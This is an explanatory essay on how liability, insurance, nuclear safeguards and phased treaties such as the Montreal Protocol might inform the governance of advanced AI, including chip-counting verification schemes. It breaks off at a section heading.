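Aviation keeps accident investigations separate from lawsuits, but airlines are still sued, and an airline that expects to pay for a crash has a reason to prevent one. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, suits an open-ended process in one respect, because a court can recognise a harm after it happens, while a regulator writing safety rules has to foresee it. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the operator, who knows the technology best.

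Strict liability leaves more of the decision about precautions to the operator than negligence does. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care, so a judge has to decide what a careful company would have done. That is difficult with a new technology, because there is no settled practice to compare with. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm even if it was careful, so the court doesn't have to judge its precautions.

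### A trillion-dollar harm and a ten-billion-dollar firm

Suppose that a firm worth \$10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing \$1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to everyone else is \$10 billion. But the firm can't pay more than it has, so it expects to pay only \$100 million. With probability $p$, harm $H$ and assets $A$, the firm's expected payment is

$$p\,\min(H,A).$$

A precaution that costs \$1 billion and removes the risk is worth \$10 billion to society, but the firm would lose \$900 million by taking it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

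Some AI companies are now worth far more than \$10 billion. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic plans to sell shares at a valuation near \$2 trillion. That exceeds the harm in the example, but the valuation depends on future profits and would collapse if the company's models caused a disaster. The victims would also have to share what was left with other creditors, and Anthropic has reportedly committed at least \$518 billion to computing over the coming decade.

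Competition can make the problem worse. Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy because it makes a firm pay a premium every year, whether or not the firm believes in the danger.

### How Price-Anderson works

In the 1950s, American utilities and reactor makers wanted limits on their liability before they would build nuclear plants. Congress agreed in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. The current rules and amounts are in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If an accident at one plant did \$5 billion of damage to the public, the system would work like this:

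1. The plant's owner takes on the whole liability, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. If the release of radiation is severe enough, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences.
2. The plant's private insurance pays the first \$500 million.
3. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, including the one that failed, split the other \$4.5 billion equally, at about \$47 million per reactor. This charge is called a retrospective premium, because they owe it only after an accident. No reactor has to pay more than \$24.7 million a year, so raising the money would take about two years.
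4. The most that each reactor can owe is \$158 million, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. That caps the industry's liability at about \$16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage above the cap, and the law doesn't say where the money would come from.

No accident has yet used up the first \$500 million. The largest payout, about \$71 million including legal costs, followed the Three Mile Island accident, and the last lawsuit over it ended in 2003. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they hadn't spent.

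Price-Anderson is better designed to compensate victims than to deter accidents. The owner who caused the \$5 billion accident would pay the same \$47 million per reactor as every other owner. Losing the reactor and its income is probably the stronger deterrent. But the equal charge does give owners a financial stake in one another's safety, which already mattered to them because they share a public reputation.

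### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say that the cap makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because owners don't pay the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, probably sooner than they would through ordinary lawsuits. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has caused more than \$90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The cap for a similar American accident would be \$47.8 billion, leaving about \$42 billion uncovered.

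If such an accident had a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of happening at a site, the cap would save the owner an expected \$420,000 a year. At 1 in 10,000, the expected saving would be \$4.2 million, nearly three times the average site's 2025 premium of \$1.5 million. Both probabilities are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real one well enough to settle the argument.

The cap is a subsidy, since taxpayers or victims cover any damage above it. But many utilities would go bankrupt long before paying \$47.8 billion, so abolishing the cap would help victims less than it might seem. Europe's pool is much smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the minimum amounts under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

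### Michigan's leaking tanks

Filling stations provide evidence that insurance can change conduct. Underground fuel tanks rust, and the leaks can contaminate drinking water. In 1988 the US government began requiring tank owners to carry at least \$1 million of cover for each leak or to join a state fund. The funds typically charged \$100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and fuel taxes paid the rest of their costs.

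By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois couldn't pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference between the states to measure the effects of risk-based insurance pricing.

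One large insurer charged \$185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and \$1,850 to insure a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who chose a double-walled tank would save more than \$5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, for an extra cost of at most \$3,000.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
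| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61 percent |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46 percent |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49 percent |

Leaks fell in all three states as stations closed and federal technical standards took effect, but they fell furthest in Michigan. Compared with Illinois, Michigan avoided roughly 3,200 leaks in eight years and about \$400 million in cleanup costs. Stations closed at almost the same rate in both states, so closures alone can't explain the difference. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that privately insured owners hid more leaks, because inspectors test a site when a tank comes out of the ground and an owner who conceals a leak risks a fine of \$11,000 a day.

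The main weakness is that only one state changed its system, and only once. Michigan also started with the most leaks, so it had the most room to improve. The comparison is between two kinds of insurance, so it doesn't show how owners would have behaved with liability alone. On that point, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found that fines after a leak gave small firms too little reason to take care, because they could escape the fines by declaring bankruptcy.

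Even after the improvement, Michigan had more than 600 leaks a year, enough for an insurer to learn which tanks were likely to leak. No insurer has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Trout expects insurers to make up for this by modelling how a disaster could happen and by sending inspectors, as nuclear insurers do. The risk is so large that they would have to pool their money, and then none would need to worry about a competitor copying its safety research. Trout may be right about research, but nuclear insurers can model pumps and pipes whose failures engineers have studied for decades, and a single pool faces less pressure to get its prices right.

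### Price-Anderson for AI

Trout would apply the nuclear system to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable for them, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. This liability would be exclusive, so businesses that used the model would not share it. Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models come to need less human direction. That seems sound for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but less so for one that users can download and alter.

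Trout thinks that raising the cap far above about \$200 billion would produce little extra care and would mostly reduce how much AI companies do. If the \$10 billion firm in the example faces the 1 percent risk every year, a fair premium under a \$200 billion cap would be \$2 billion a year. That is twenty times what the firm expected to pay without insurance, but only a fifth of the expected harm. The firm might well decide not to build the model. Trout regards lower activity as a drawback, but people who think the expected harm exceeds the benefits would see it as the purpose of the charge.

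*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats civil nuclear power as the closest parallel, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI. Two features of the nuclear scheme would be hard to copy. First, most of its money comes from spreading the cost over 95 reactors, whereas five AI developers splitting \$200 billion would owe \$40 billion each. Second, instruments can detect a radioactive release, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident. For example, a court might struggle to establish whether a model gave a terrorist any help that mattered.

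### Relying on the courts

Some people in the industry think liability makes new rules unnecessary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September that AI companies have a strong incentive to prevent harm because they would otherwise face "significant" liability (CNA, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent to improve security. The investor Joe Lonsdale made a similar case in an interview shared by David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI. Marcus (2026, *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*) agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but says this is no argument against regulation.

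Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, notes that product liability and negligence law already apply to AI, and that several judges have let cases proceed past the first stage (Khan, in *Slippery slop*). Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from many claims over what their users post. It may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content, according to a Moody's report cited in the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Khan wants mandatory testing and independent supervision in addition to liability.

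Meta's own record shows why. Weeks before Zuckerberg's statement, it agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to \$18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The sum is large even for Meta, but the settlement came years after the products had reached those children.

The article in Common Dreams makes a more basic objection. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, but no one can pay for an existential catastrophe. The article therefore calls for licences, testing before release and legal power to halt an activity, with insurance as one of the licence conditions. It also proposes that executives who override safety findings face personal liability that neither the company nor an insurer can cover. *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk*, by another writer in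 Common Dreams, favours criminal prosecution, mainly for smaller disasters such as a hacked traffic system. Personal liability adds little compensation, because an executive has less money than the company, but bankruptcy doesn't remove the threat of prison.

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make companies pay before a catastrophe. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable disaster that the developer had risked. If the disaster has probability $p$ and harm $H$, and the smaller accident has probability $q$, the extra payment is

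$$\frac{pH}{q}.$$

In the earlier example, if the smaller accident has a 10 percent chance, the extra payment is \$100 billion, ten times what the firm is worth. Weil's idea therefore works best for very rich companies or for dangers that give frequent warnings. A court would also have to estimate $p$, whose value experts dispute.

### What insurers will cover

Developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as Trout's plan would require. The Hindustan Times article, a Wall Street Journal report from October, mentions a Munich Re policy for AI model errors that pays at most \$50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. He has an interest in saying so, but the head of the insurance broker Marsh Risk also thinks insurers have too little capacity.

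One reason is that many AI losses could arrive together. If an insurer sells $n$ policies, each with a loss whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, and the losses have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average loss is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If an insurer covers 10,000 fuel tanks whose losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss is $\sigma/100$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for one tank. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about $0.32\sigma$, and selling more policies hardly reduces it. *The coverage gap* cites remarks to the Financial Times by Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of \$400 million or \$500 million at one company, but can't price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

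Insurers are also starting to exclude AI from the policies of ordinary businesses that use it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and harm from advertising, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply them.

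In April, *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (Jones Day, 2026) explained that many businesses still have cover because most older policies don't mention AI. But they can lose that cover whenever a policy comes up for renewal. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability insurance and that most clients hadn't checked their policies. Marsh has told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

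Ordinary American insurance policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides separate cover for them. Insurers are now adding AI exclusions, with nothing comparable to replace the lost cover.

Insurance could still influence AI companies in small ways. Insurers often test a model before they cover it, which amounts to an audit. Sacks has suggested that if a company's staff report a safety problem under the White House accord, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny cover for lawsuits against the company's executives. That would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage staff from putting it in writing.

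Some people in the industry want the US government to provide a backstop for AI liabilities. Price-Anderson and Michigan's tank fund are both precedents for this. Michigan's fund charged careful and careless owners the same fee until it ran out of money.

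## International inspection of nuclear material

Insurance and lawsuits are little use against a government that is secretly building a bomb, so governments have tried to control the material a bomb needs, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Today the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects such material. The first American plan, in 1946, would have gone much further and put it under international ownership.

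### An agency to own the mines

In March 1946 a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the first atomic bombs, drew up the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for the State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the group thought inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed a United Nations agency that would own and run every uranium mine and every plant able to make bomb material. The agency would supply fuel to national power stations and spread its own plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The consultants also believed the agency could "denature" fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which turned out to be impossible.

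Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, made it harsher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources and end with the United States giving up its bombs. A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All atomic weapons would be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

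Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet refusal to suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance, and the order of the plan's stages supports this explanation. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

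Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. After August 1945 he committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a conflict between transparency and security that did not depend on Stalin's character. Let $x$ be how much inspectors are allowed to see. The other side feels safe only if $x\ge a$, which is enough to reveal a hidden weapons programme, and the inspected country feels safe only if $x\le b$, beyond which it exposes itself to attack. An agreement is possible only if

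$$a\le b.$$

In 1946 the United States wanted to search the Soviet Union, a vast and closed country, for secret nuclear plants. The Soviet government feared that American bombers would then know where to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have satisfied both governments.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure had more causes than it needed. If so, a fairer plan would probably have failed too, and the case only weakly supports the lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues draw about fairness. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. American support for the plan was also shallow, partly because many officials expected the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly for years. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

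### Keeping accounts of plutonium

Governments eventually settled for inspection. They founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire any, accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, and may get help with civilian nuclear power. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think this bargain became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich says that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

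The inspection system, known as safeguards, works roughly like this:

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it.
2. The plant's operator measures what comes in and goes out, and reports the figures through the government.
3. Inspectors visit to count containers, weigh some of them and take samples for the IAEA's own laboratory.
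4. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal can't keep anyone out of a container, but it shows that someone has opened it.
5. At least once a year the operator takes a complete inventory, and the inspectors check whether the books balance.

If a plant starts the year with $B$ kilograms of plutonium, receives or produces $R$, ships out $S$ and ends with $E$, the amount missing is

$$M=B+R-S-E.$$

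The IAEA judges $M$ against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

At an ordinary power station this is fairly easy, because the fuel comes in large assemblies that an inspector can count. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kilograms a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1 percent at such plants, so the records could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had taken anything.

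Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest operators. Suppose the 1 percent is a standard deviation. If the IAEA wants a 95 percent chance of noticing a theft and at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the amount missing must be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kilograms, which is enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Balancing the books every month would reduce the figure to about 22 kilograms for plutonium that disappears within one month. Someone who took a little every month could still take more in total without being detected, especially if the same faulty instrument distorted every measurement.

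In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that an older reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than they had calculated it should. They later explained most of the gap, and there was no sign of theft, but no one could have ruled it out from the accounts alone. At the largest plants, the IAEA therefore relies heavily on cameras, its own instruments inside the pipework, and inspectors who are present whenever the plant runs.

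### Iraq hid its programme and North Korea was caught

Accounts can't reveal material that a government never declared. In the 1980s inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium, partly in buildings on the same site that the inspectors did not enter. The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. That June inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

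The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a stronger, voluntary agreement. Countries that join must also declare their uranium mines, their factories for enrichment equipment and their relevant research. Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test it for traces of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but a government with something to hide can decline to join.

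Inspectors had already caught North Korea through laboratory work of this kind. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times and probably had more plutonium than it declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its known plutonium plants under IAEA seals and cameras. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

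Deterring cheating requires both a good chance of detection and a serious penalty. In Iraq the chance of detection was close to zero. Inspectors caught North Korea thirteen years before its first nuclear test, but no government was willing to risk a war to stop it. The Additional Protocol partly fixes the problem of detection, but it does not make governments more willing to act when inspectors find a violation.

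Inspection has worked best when a government wanted to be believed. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 after dismantling its six warheads and opened its production records and sites to the IAEA. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's daily operating logs to work out how much enriched uranium it should have produced, and found no sign that any was missing.

### Half of McNamara's list

President Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear states proved too high, as did one by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a document in which McNamara expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

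Only China and Israel had the bomb by then. India tested one in 1974, and South Africa later built warheads and gave them up. So four of the eight countries McNamara picked eventually built the bomb, and he missed Pakistan and North Korea. Of the other four, Australia, Japan and West Germany were under American military protection, which suggests that alliances did much to keep countries from building the bomb. But the United States also pressed its allies to sign the NPT, so it's hard to separate the effect of the alliances from that of the treaty.

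Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the tendency of countries uninterested in nuclear weapons to join it. They found that members were still substantially less likely to pursue the weapons. This is better evidence of the treaty's effect than a failed forecast, though it depends on how well their model captures why countries joined.

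Export controls also made bombs harder to build. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on a list of equipment that members would sell only under safeguards. American pressure also stopped France from selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

The controls did less to stop designs from spreading. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied enrichment designs in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. No inventory showed a loss because the original drawings stayed with the Dutch.

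### Iran after the strikes

Iran has been an NPT member throughout its dispute with the IAEA. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, it limited enrichment to 3.67 percent, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran later began enriching to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment, so inspectors could measure Iran's stockpile of 60 percent uranium but could not stop Iran from producing it. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the IAEA's estimate of the stockpile on 13 June 2025 as 440.9 kilograms. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

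On 13 June 2025, Israel began a twelve-day war, which the United States joined, with strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The day before, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to see it on the 13th. The visit never took place, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. By November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones.

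A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending it, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. China and Russia objected.

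In November the IAEA told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. Libnanews points out that this is not evidence of diversion. Grossi suggested that inspectors return in small steps. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections of bombed sites while it refused to condemn the bombing (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

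Iran also accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, and says that wartime inspections would help them choose targets. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* sets out these arguments. They may be an excuse, but the Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1946. Attacks on inspected sites make a government less willing to grant access, while everyone else will demand more of it because they are uncertain about 440 kilograms of uranium.

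The inspectors' knowledge also goes out of date. They could state the size of Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram on the day the war began, but eighteen months later nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where it is. If the inspectors return, they will have to measure everything again, including material that may be under rubble.

### Chips as the new uranium

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an IAEA-like body for the most advanced AI in May 2023, and Guterres backed the idea the next month. Demis Hassabis has also pointed to the IAEA as a model, according to AI Frontiers. Algorithms can't be weighed like nuclear material, so most detailed versions of the idea would have inspectors count the specialised chips used to train large models.

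In some ways chips are easier to track than plutonium. They come as separate items, like fuel assemblies, and a maker can give each one a serial number. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, on machines that only one Dutch company can build. An inspectorate could start from the makers' sales records, follow each chip to its owner, and visit the large data centres to check that the chips are there.

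The IAEA's significant quantity has a rough equivalent. If training a model takes $C$ operations, and each chip performs $s$ operations a second, is in effective use for a share $u$ of the time and runs for $t$ seconds, the number of chips needed is

$$n=\frac{C}{s\,u\,t}.$$

Thomas suggested a threshold of $C=10^{26}$ operations for an American AI regulator. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that. A 90-day training run at the threshold would then need about 32,000 chips. With their cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company.

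The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes from year to year, but the number of chips needed to train an AI system can fall quickly. A developer willing to wait a year instead of 90 days could do the same training with about 8,000 chips. Better algorithms also reduce the number. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, 4,000 chips would be enough for the 90-day run after two years. They would use less than 6 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. The inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would subject more universities and ordinary businesses to inspection.

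Small errors in the count would matter here too. If there were 10 million such chips in the world (an invented figure) and inspectors lost track of 1 percent, the missing 100,000 would be enough for three of the 90-day runs. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought a similar number of restricted AI chips into China the year before. Their median estimate was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

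Inspectors would also need to know what each chip had been doing. The same chip can train a new model or run an old one for customers, and it keeps no trace of past work comparable to the particles that nuclear inspectors collect by wiping surfaces. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a partial solution in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later provide a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to check whether each led from one fingerprint to the next. This might work for chips that inspectors know about, but it can't help them find others.

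Counting chips would not reveal that a model had been stolen, because the thief needs only enough chips to use the model, not to train it. Khan's stolen drawings are a closer precedent for model theft than diverted uranium is. However, his customers still had to build thousands of high-precision centrifuges, while someone with a stolen model can start using it almost at once.

The count also would not show whether a particular model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) emphasises that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. An AI inspectorate could therefore enforce a limit on computation more easily than a limit on danger.

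### Inspecting the strongest countries

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is fairly optimistic that governments can reduce the technical problem of verification to a level they have managed with nuclear weapons, if they concentrate on hardware and start developing methods early. He is less confident that they will accept the burden, since AI security was a low priority when he wrote. Akash Wasil (2024), whose article Hatz also reviews, points to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the lack of agreement about AI's risks. The case of North Korea suggests that the problems Wasil raises are harder to solve than the technical one.

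The countries that matter most for AI have the least experience of being inspected. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares several possible regimes and observes that the IAEA mainly monitors regional powers. The five nuclear powers under the NPT choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors, and their weapons programmes stay closed. An AI inspectorate that worked this way would check countries that were behind in AI and leave out most of the frontier developers, which are in the United States and China.

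Great powers have accepted intrusive inspection at least once. Under a 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of a banned one, so the Americans installed a large X-ray machine to tell the two apart. Hickey (2024), also covered in Hatz's review, concludes from that treaty that controlling AI would also require a reliable way to distinguish permitted systems from restricted ones. A data centre that trains models looks almost the same as one that serves customers.

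Both governments could give up those missiles because they had others that could hit the same targets. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more warheads once it is certain it could retaliate, while nobody can yet see a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. This makes a limit on AI harder to accept than a limit on warheads.

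Sharing information about data centres could also be dangerous. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that rival powers deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to attack the infrastructure it depends on. An attacker could use an inspectorate's list of large data centres to find targets. A government that had seen Iran's declared sites attacked would have reason to keep some of its own data centres off the list.

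*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work towards AI far beyond human ability until it can be done safely. Members would track chips and check how their owners used them. They would also ban some research, including work that would make the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would address the problem of better algorithms, but inspectors would then have to watch researchers as well as machines, and researchers can write down a new training method in a notebook.

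Governments have done little to prepare for such a system. In 2025 the US Commerce Department cancelled a rule on where companies could export advanced AI chips, two days before it was due to take effect, according to NIPP, an American defence policy institute. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that July.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to choose between three approaches. The first is a treaty like the NPT, with added rules on how members may use AI. This has the strongest precedent but may work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. The second is intrusive verification, which would cover more of the risks but may face unsolvable technical problems. The third is an international monopoly on the most advanced AI, much like the agency that Oppenheimer's group wanted. It would need less monitoring, because inspectors would only have to make sure that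 nobody else was building such systems. But the United States and China would have to hand over their most advanced AI, and even Baruch's 1946 plan let the Americans keep their bombs until the last stage.

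## Treaties that tighten over time, and how treaties perform on average

Governments that can't agree on a strict treaty can sign a weak one and tighten it later. The best-known success of this approach is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main threat to the layer was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

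### Half the CFCs at first

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. In 1985 governments signed a framework treaty that committed them to research and further talks, but not to any cuts. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the same year. When negotiators finished the protocol in September 1987, researchers were still flying aircraft into the hole to find out whether CFCs had caused it.

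The first cuts were modest. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the late 1990s, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. But the treaty also gave its members ways to go further:

1. Expert panels report at least every four years on the science, the damage and the available substitutes.
2. Members can then make an "adjustment", such as an earlier end date for a chemical already on the list. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. The adjustment binds every member within months, without a new treaty. Adding a chemical to the list takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.
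3. Members may not trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, unless those countries follow the limits anyway.
4. Under a deal from 1990, richer members pay into a fund that covers the cost of switching for poorer ones, which also have later deadlines.

In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. China and India joined only after the others agreed to create the fund. Eventually every country joined. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with gases called HFCs, which don't harm ozone but strongly warm the climate, so in 2016 members added HFCs to the list.

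*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* recommends the same design, a framework treaty with later protocols, for other problems. It also warns that negotiations may fail or produce an unworkable treaty, and that any benefits come late. Even the ozone negotiations, which were unusually quick, took eleven years from the framework treaty to end CFCs in industrial countries.

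Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 percent of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production had grown by 3 percent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. The simulation probably overstates the treaty's effect, because governments would have reacted long before then. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States by far more than it cost, even if no other country took part. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that many countries had cut emissions before they had to, and argued that the treaty mostly formalized what its members already wanted to do. Their argument explains the first cuts better than why China and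 India joined.

### The missing CFC-11

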